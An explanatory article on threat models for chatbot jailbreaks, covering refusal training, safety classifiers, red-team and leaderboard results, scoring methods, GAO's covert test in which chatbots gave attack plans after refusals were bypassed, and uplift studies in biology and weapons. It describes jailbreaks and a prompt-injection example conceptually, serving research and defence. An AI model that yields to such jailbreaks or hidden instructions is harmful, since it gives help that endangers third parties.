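# Threat models for jailbreaks: when making a chatbot say harmful things matters, and when it does not

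## What a jailbreak is and what a threat model asks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its developer built safeguards to block. The usual targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The blocked output ranges from insults to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Companies and governments work hard to find jailbreaks before anyone hostile does. But whether a successful jailbreak leads to harm depends on facts that the conversation does not show, such as who typed the prompt and what else that person could have done. Security engineers set out such facts in a threat model.

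### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model learns from a large amount of text, including material that its developer does not want it to pass on. The basic remedy is refusal training, in which the developer takes the model after its general training and trains it further on requests it should decline, until it also declines similar ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes refusal training for requests for help with deploying malware or stealing credentials. The trained model is meant to follow instructions but also to decline some of them, and Business Standard's *Explained* traces jailbreaks to the gap between those two aims.

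Developers therefore surround the model with classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described a design in which one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model produced it. The training examples for both came from a "constitution", a written account of which content is harmful and which is permissible, so the developer could revise the rules and retrain the classifiers when a new danger came up.

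A classifier that checks an answer without the question can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a single classifier that reads both together. Running a large classifier on every conversation takes too much compute, so the paper's final system first screens all traffic with a check that needs very little, then passes only about 5.5% to a classifier that needs more. In a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system flagged about one query in 2,000. OpenAI's card describes a similar two-step process for hacking requests. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them, so an attacker who gets past the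 model may still lose the account.

A harmless case shows what a jailbreak does to all this. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels and must not give away endings. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the bot declines. The reader then wraps the same question in some extra text, and the bot names the butler. The extra text has taught the bot nothing about the novel. It knew the ending all along, and only the refusal has gone. The definition in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) fits the case: a workaround that wraps a forbidden prompt in additional content so that the system answers anyway. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

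The jailbreak is narrow if the reader's extra text works only for that one novel, and universal if it works when put around a question about any novel in the catalogue. A universal jailbreak is thus one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares it to a reusable key in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a serious project, such as making a chemical weapon, raises many questions, and a single answer is not enough to complete it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reasonably caution in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a narrow jailbreak can also be dangerous if it gets the chatbot to answer questions in a high-risk field.

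### How hard the safeguards are to beat

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined, but the effort required varies enormously. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold difference in expert time between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. He attributed the gain to engineering investment, because a model's score on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance. This suggests that greater capability alone does not make models much harder to jailbreak.

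Anthropic published one of the stronger results in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) test the classifiers around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on a list of grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody found a strategy that passed on all eight questions.

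CNAS reports this as "zero universal jailbreaks", which is correct if a universal jailbreak must succeed on all eight questions, but generous under a looser definition. After 30 hours, the red-teamers did find one attack that Cunningham and colleagues class as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. That seems to meet the definition they quote from Sharma and colleagues, in which a universal jailbreak works consistently on a majority of the target questions in a field. A footnote about an earlier version of the system gives another reason for caution. Participants in the company's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, found no jailbreak that succeeded on all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

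GPT-5.5 fared worse. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it would block AISI's.

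The widest like-for-like comparison is in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. In July 2026 the team ran the same attacks against four flagship models, asking for help in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from combinations of mostly public techniques and built another 500 with expert guidance. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

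| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal by this standard. The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend on the search, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a real criminal would spend.

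A zero in the table does not show that a model cannot be jailbroken. FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. OpenAI's fixes may explain the difference, or the choice of attacks may, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which are often more powerful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so he is not criticizing a rival's test. CNAS adds that within hours AISI had a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges.

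*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to measure the models' own refusals, with classifiers as a further barrier. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's test requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. The comparison is loose because the two sets of attacks differ, but it suggests that the classifiers provided much of the protection.

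### What a threat model asks

A threat model is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can do, what else they could use and who gets hurt. It comes from computer security, where engineers use it to decide which weaknesses deserve attention first. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe the security problem as an interplay of a valuable asset, an adversary who intends harm and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit; of these three, a jailbreak supplies only the vulnerability.

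The attacker might be a bored teenager, a fraud gang or a state laboratory, and their goals differ. The teenager may be content with a screenshot of a rude answer, while the laboratory needs a procedure that works. Access matters because the provider can monitor every attempt made through an ordinary account, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, can remove the safeguards and doesn't need a jailbreak. The attacker's alternatives include search engines, textbooks, other models and knowledgeable accomplices. What the attacker could achieve with those alone is the baseline, and uplift is whatever the jailbreak adds to it in speed, scale or chance of success. The victim may be a stranger, the company that runs the chatbot, or the person typing.

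The attacker of the detective-novel bot is an impatient reader who wants the culprit's name and could have found it by turning to the last page. The only person the jailbreak might harm is that reader. All of this would still be true if the jailbreak worked every time on every novel in the catalogue.

Researchers who study attacks on AI have often skipped these questions. In 2018, the field dealt largely with images altered slightly so that a computer would mislabel them. That year, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defending against such images mostly studied abstract games with no tie to a specific security concern. Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that researchers refined mathematically sophisticated attacks while actual attackers got by with simple tactics.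 Both criticisms apply fairly directly to chatbots. A jailbreak study that reports only the share of forbidden prompts it unblocked has measured a vulnerability without describing the adversary.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections, which people often confuse, also differ in who attacks whom. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the person or firm it works for. Suppose the detective-novel bot can also see readers' accounts, and a stranger posts a book review containing a hidden instruction to send out the reader's home address. A reader who asks for a summary of the reviews has broken no rule and is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and works against the developer's rules, and any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. Not everyone uses the terms this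 way. Lin and colleagues use "prompt injection" for an attacker forcing a model past its own safety filters, which would be a jailbreak under CNAS's definition.

### From a bypass to a harm

Most concerns about jailbreaks involve a chatbot giving someone instructions for doing something harmful. For this to cause harm, the instructions must be usable and provide more help than the attacker could get elsewhere, and someone must act on them.

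Usable output is correct, specific and complete enough to move a person closer to causing the harm. A jailbreak does not guarantee usable output, because the model can answer a forbidden question incorrectly, and Cunningham and colleagues note that some kinds of jailbreak tend to make the model less capable. The output must also offer more than the person could get elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, treats the gain over existing means as the most important part of its draft rating for cyber jailbreaks. Acting on the output takes intent, and often money, materials and practical skill that a chatbot cannot provide. If the output is useless, the same information is free online, or nobody with the means wants to use it, the harm stays near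 zero however easy the safeguards were to bypass.

Because attackers have alternatives, how much one developer's safeguards matter also depends on other developers' safeguards. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. As long as a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs about $58 to find, breaking a better-defended model helps an attacker little with any question that Grok can answer equally well. It helps a great deal if that model is also more capable and the question is hard enough for the difference to matter.

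Some cases do not fit this chain. Sometimes the text itself does the harm, as when a chatbot produces abuse aimed at a real person or encourages someone in despair to harm themselves. Nobody has to follow instructions or obtain materials, and it hardly matters whether the text is available elsewhere. In other cases, a chatbot that can open customer records, issue refunds or run code may do the damage once someone has jailbroken it, with no person needed to carry out the last step.

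A bypass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on questions a tester chose, covers only one link in this chain. A rate of 90% on questions that any public library could answer may matter less than a single success on a question that almost nobody can answer. A low rate does not limit the damage either. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers had one serious find in about 198,000 attempts, but people can copy and share a finished jailbreak, and everyone who has it can use it until the developer notices and closes the gap.

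## When forbidden output is usable

Once someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards, harm depends next on whether the answer is usable, or actionable. An actionable answer must be correct, specific and complete enough, and it must suit the person's skills, money and equipment. Jailbreaks often produce text that breaks the developer's rules but would not help anyone who tried to follow it.

### Breaking a rule without helping anyone

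Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot never to reveal how the shop makes its sourdough, and two customers jailbreak it. One gets general advice about patience, good flour and a very hot oven. The other gets the weights in grams, the water temperature, the order of the steps and the hours of rest between them. Both answers break the bakery's rule, but only the second has enough detail for the customer to bake the loaf.

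The second answer may still fail. If the bot invented the amount of salt, the bread may be inedible, and if it left out how to prepare the starter, the dough won't rise. A recipe for a professional steam oven is little use to a customer with a small electric one. A trained baker could fix most of these faults from experience, but a beginner, who needs the most help, might not notice them until the bread was baked. The same text can therefore be usable for one reader and useless to another.

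Errors matter more in long procedures. If a recipe has ten steps and the bot has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the whole recipe has only about a 35% chance of being right (0.9^10). With twenty steps, the chance is about 12%. In practice, the odds are better when a person can see that a step has failed and try again. A baker can usually do this, but someone working with explosives may be injured or killed by the first failure.

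Rule-breaking is also a poor guide to danger because the rules vary. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that leading models follow very different content policies. A chatbot that helps novelists brainstorm might reasonably produce material that a maths tutor for children should not. They also note that public libraries and Wikipedia hold plenty of the crime-related information that chatbots refuse to give. If a pupil jailbreaks the maths tutor into writing a gory short story, the tutor's operator has a faulty product, but the story doesn't bring anyone closer to committing a violent act.

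### Why counting refusals overstates the harm

Early jailbreak studies often used a crude scoring method in which a program searched each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot assist", and counted every answer without one as a success. This method would count both of the bakery's customers as successful.

A jailbreak's reported success rate can be much higher than the share of requests that produce a usable answer. Suppose a tester sends 100 forbidden requests and the chatbot refuses 20. Of the 80 answers, 50 are vague, 15 contain an error serious enough to ruin the result, and 15 would work. If every answer counts as a success, the reported success rate is 80%, although only 15% of the requests produced a usable answer.

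Changes in how chatbots decline make the count even less reliable. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, attributed many reported success rates partly to a trend away from judgmental refusals. It also said many safety benchmarks do not match what recent industry policies require. A bakery bot might politely respond to the forbidden question with general facts about sourdough and the dates of the next baking class. That reply does not reveal the secret, but a program that looks for refusal phrases would record it as a jailbreak.

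Wang and colleagues want testers to set a specific goal before they begin and decide what would count as reaching it. They expect most results to be a matter of degree, and they cite the field's move from keyword matching to grading against a list of criteria.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) proposes a score of this kind. A language model first checks whether the chatbot refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of the two ratings, rescaled to between zero and one. The answer given to the bakery's first customer would rate low for specificity, and the answer given to the second would rate high.

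Souly and colleagues found that earlier scoring methods overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgements, partly because techniques that defeat refusal can also degrade the answer. When they applied these techniques to a model that rarely refused anything, its answers got worse.

However, their score can reward answers that are convincing but wrong. A baking recipe with ten times too much salt can still be specific, fluent and confident, and a human or machine grader who knows little about baking may well give it full marks.

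### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to check whether a forbidden answer is correct, since few researchers can or should try out instructions for a weapon. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They set models up to refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their responses against the known answers.

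The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses in the process:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy before

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems without safeguards and 60 through a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

The tax differed widely between techniques, even between some that got past the refusals about equally often. Some techniques removed most of the model's accuracy, while others reduced it only a little. An attacker who can choose will pick a technique that preserves accuracy, so an average over many techniques understates how useful jailbreaks are to a careful attacker. A casual user who copies the first jailbreak that seems to work may lose much more accuracy without knowing it.

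It is unclear how well these losses predict the quality of dangerous instructions. A math problem usually needs a chain of reasoning, and one mistake ruins the answer. Much of a practical procedure is recall, which a jailbreak might disrupt less. On the other hand, a multiple-choice biology question requires far less from a model than a full procedure does.

It is also unclear how much of the tax persists in stronger models. Cunningham and colleagues' remark about weakened models suggests that it still existed in January 2026. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) separate a jailbreak's chance of success from the harmfulness of its output. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed but can make their output more harmful by adding detail.

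Even if jailbreaks always reduced accuracy by the same proportion, the danger would grow as models improved, because what matters to an attacker is the quality of the answers they still get. Suppose that, without a jailbreak, an older model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and a newer one answers 95%. If a jailbreak reduces the newer model's accuracy by a fifth, it still answers 76% correctly, more than the older model does without a jailbreak.

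### Grading against an unguarded model

In Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, a jailbreak instead succeeded only if the answer scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. In the bakery example, suppose the grader has a list of 20 details that a good sourdough recipe should contain, and the bot supplies 16 of them when it has no instructions to keep secrets. A customer's jailbroken answer must then supply at least eight. The paragraph about patience and a hot oven might supply one, so it would fail, although it would count as a success if the grader only checked whether the bot refused.

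The comparison separates information the safeguards held back from information the model never had. A chatbot with no information about bread can't give a good recipe, so its failure to give one isn't evidence that its safeguards work. But because the standard is what the unguarded chatbot can supply, a jailbroken answer can pass without being actionable. If the unguarded chatbot supplies only four of the 20 details, a jailbroken answer passes with two, which is too few to bake from.

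A fail does not prove that an answer is safe either. An answer with seven of the 20 details fails, but those seven may include the one detail that a trained baker did not know. A patient customer could also ask several times and combine the answers. So the threshold of one half is useful for comparing successive versions of the safeguards, but it does not mark the point at which an answer becomes dangerous. That point depends on the reader, and it probably moves as models improve, because half of a very good answer can be more useful than all of a poor one.

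### The GAO test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, took a more practical approach in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary users of four chatbots, tried to get help planning attacks, and then checked as much of the result as they safely could. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO report published on 18 November, describes the tests.

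GAO chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini because usage statistics showed they were the four most popular platforms. Experts helped it choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced their names with letters, so readers can't tell which chatbot gave which answers. The investigators used that spring's consumer versions, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

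All four platforms refused at first. The investigators bypassed the refusals with common techniques, and each platform supplied the information for a plan in under 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Some safeguards took effect only after the investigators had the information they wanted. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

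#### Who called the plans viable

GAO reached the verdict itself, based on research, surveillance and interviews with experts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) recounts an interview GAO produced with Kevin Walsh, a director there who worked on the investigation. He said outside experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Walsh told Cybernews for *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions and reached that conclusion.

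The bomb squad commander's judgement is better evidence than a score for how convincing an answer sounds, because the commander knows how explosives behave. But it is still based on a written description, and an expert may fill small gaps in the instructions without noticing, where a beginner could get stuck.

GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK lists a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers that the chatbots overlooked. Cybernews reports that Walsh described the two platforms in the bombing scenario as "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. That is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, because GAO shows that only those two platforms suggested exact dates. Perhaps he meant only the technical instructions. These mistakes do not show that the plans were useless, since an attacker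 could correct them by visiting the site or checking a calendar.

#### What the chatbots contributed

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators assembled the attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The summary of the findings is less precise and describes each platform as generating a plan. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO referred the company to its account of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

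The objection matters because how actionable output is depends partly on how complete it is and how well it fits the user's means. If the investigators supplied a missing step themselves, the chatbot's output was less complete than the finished plan. And if they knew which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, the test does not show that a beginner would have reached the same plan. Publishing the prompts might have settled this, but GAO withheld them so that nobody could copy the experiment. That was a sensible precaution, though it makes the result hard for outsiders to check. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the findings.

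OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the conversations, and FedScoop mentions three that OpenAI considered short of its own policies. If those were the only ones, fewer than 1% of the responses broke the rules. Walsh said one company, probably OpenAI given the numbers, had found that about a third of GAO's more than 300 prompts got benign answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. He was not reassured, and said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after".

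Both accounts can be true. A few bad answers may have contained the essential information, or someone with a plan may have combined many harmless answers into something dangerous. The investigators may also have relied heavily on what they already knew. In any of these cases, the share of answers that break a policy is a poor guide to whether someone gets actionable output. The bakery's empty paragraph broke the rule but helped nobody, while permitted answers about flour, water and oven temperatures could teach a customer most of what they need to bake the secret loaf.

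#### What went untested

GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. According to MeriTalk, GAO said success would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots supplied, and Walsh pointed out that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user. The investigators did not test every instruction, and they modified some of the checks for safety. Nobody knows, therefore, whether a person who followed the plans would have built a working device without expert help, reached the target and escaped notice along the way.

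GAO concluded, according to FedScoop, that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm". The evidence supports this as a possibility but doesn't give a probability. It also doesn't show how often an ordinary user would succeed, because GAO ran only one test on each platform and its investigators kept going when a chatbot refused. The four tests show that these safeguards could fail in this way, but GAO agreed with Anthropic that they are too few to rank the companies.

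The accounts GAO used also limit the result. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, replied that it moderates accounts differently by type, and that GAO's paid accounts in the United States had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If so, an attacker with a free account might have met more resistance than GAO did, but one willing to pay for a subscription would not.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI replayed the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and got more refusals and safer alternatives. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the check itself, and replaying fixed prompts is an easier test than facing a determined person who, like GAO's investigators, tries something else after a refusal.

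The largest gap is the lack of a comparison without chatbots. Anthropic complained that GAO had no baseline and so no measure of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says the danger is that the platforms combined it in hours "rather than weeks or months". Yet when Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had any advantage over ordinary internet searches, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The 12 hours are a limit that GAO observed in its tests, but the weeks or months are only an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Without a second group doing the same task with only a search engine, the test can't show how much time the chatbots saved.

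## What a jailbreak adds to the attacker's other options

Anthropic's objection to the GAO test, that it had no baseline, applies to most demonstrations of jailbreaks. An answer can be correct, specific and complete and still make no difference, because the attacker could have got just as far without it. For the chance of success, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the jailbreak − chance of success without it

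Suppose 100 home bakers try to copy the bakery's secret sourdough using cookbooks, videos and a few loaves from the shop, and 30 manage it. Another 100 have all of that plus the recipe from a jailbroken chatbot, and 40 manage it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, not 40, because about 30 of the second group would have succeeded without the recipe.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead, which here is 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3. A ratio can make a small increase look large when the baseline is tiny. If a jailbreak raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the chance is four times as high, but 1,000 attempts produce only three more successes. Those three matter if each does serious harm, as a bomb would.

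A jailbreak adds only the help that the safeguards would have withheld. The bakery's bot answers permitted questions about flour and oven temperatures, so a customer may bake better with it than with cookbooks alone, even if the safeguards work perfectly. Most uplift trials compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, so they measure all of the chatbot's help, including help that requires no jailbreak.

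### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for judging what open-weight models add to the risk of misuse. They call this addition the marginal risk, and measure it against closed models, older technology such as web search, or another suitable reference point. The method carries over to jailbreaks with little change. Suppose a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write emails that trick people into revealing their bank passwords. The six steps would run as follows:

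1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse. A lone fraudster and a state agency need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk. Fraudsters sent such emails long before chatbots could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the chatbot's emails are no more convincing than the fraudster's own, or if the filters stop both equally well, the jailbreak has added little.
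5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, for instance by using AI to build better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the filters will keep up as chatbots improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies could not show an increased risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong.

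They also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk of open-weight models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They rated it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because the models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person and good defences seemed hard to build. The marginal risk of jailbreaks probably also depends on the kind of misuse.

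The answers can also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, that by October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

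### The argument that jailbreaks add little

On one view, a jailbreak mostly gives attackers information they could get elsewhere or can't use. They can often find the same information in a library or online, and if they want a machine to explain it, they can use a model whose safeguards barely work. Once they have the explanation, they may still need to obtain materials and do skilled physical work, which a chatbot can't do for them.

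The argument is strong because any one of these claims would be enough to show that a jailbreak adds little. If the information is easy to find and use without help, for example, it doesn't matter how good unguarded models are. Someone who claims that a jailbreak adds a lot must therefore show, for the same harm, that the information was hard to get or use, that no unguarded model could supply it, and that it was what the attacker lacked.

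But the claims also have to be true of the harm in question, and harms differ a good deal. Physical obstacles make it harder to build a biological weapon, for example, but a cyberattack may have no physical step at all.

### Facts are public, but know-how is harder to get

Kapoor and colleagues note that language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. They add that access to information may not be the main barrier to an attack.

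How much a jailbreak adds depends on the kind of information the attacker needs. A baker, for example, can learn from any cookbook that sourdough needs salt. Choosing one recipe out of hundreds to suit a particular flour and oven takes more judgement. If the loaf comes out flat, the baker needs someone to work out what went wrong, because a cookbook can't diagnose that particular loaf. People learn how dough feels when it is ready for the oven mostly through practice. A jailbreak adds least when the attacker needs facts. It could add much more to selection and troubleshooting, where the attacker would otherwise need an expert.

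Models do very well on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a test of specialized questions about troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The best model got 43.8% right, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. AISI also found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing experimental protocols. If the answers were easy to find online, the experts should have done better.

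A model's test score does not show how much it helps a beginner, who may ask the wrong questions or believe the wrong answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured this help for people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with the models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests with expert results.

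This is good evidence against the idea that a search engine is just as useful. It is less clearly evidence about jailbreaks, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so much of the uplift may have been available to anyone with an account. The study was also fairly small, with 10 participants from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific training and programming experience. The models working alone often did better than the people using them, so a more skilful user might have gained more.

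#### Trials of attack planning

Uplift is harder to find when researchers ask people to plan an attack instead of answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an early trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the two groups' plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up about 64% of the time if the model made no difference). The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

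Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, then ran a larger trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had little or no training in the relevant science. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and used a model to revise the plan on the second. Another used only a search engine, and a third used the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The design distinguishes help with improving an existing plan from help with producing one from scratch, since a model might be good at only one of these.

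Plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions that the graders rated as good as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Both results can be true because uplift is the difference between the groups. A person with a search engine may also write a good plan, or the instructions may improve one part of a plan that fails elsewhere. The lack of confirmed uplift for the other three kinds of weapon doesn't rule out an effect, especially a small one.

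### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no experience of laboratory biology. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

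The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, made up the core sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and some practice with language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

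Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The language-model group had one fewer completion, so the difference is in the opposite direction from uplift.

The models did seem to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the first group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The researchers chose this analysis after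 the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to measure.

The transcripts suggest why the help did not go further. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got specific DNA sequences and chemicals wrong, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the baking example, because a video can show what healthy cells or well-kneaded dough look like, which a written answer mostly can't.

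#### How far the result reaches

The trial supports the view that a lack of practical skill holds beginners back. It is especially relevant to jailbreaks because the models ran without safety classifiers, one of the main barriers a jailbreak is meant to defeat, and most participants still failed.

But the trial doesn't show that the models had no effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A much larger group or more time might have revealed a difference.

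The conditions also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The laboratory was fully equipped and stocked with the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real beginner would face more obstacles, but a chatbot might help with some of those too. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But such trials were very small, with about 8 to 10 participants.

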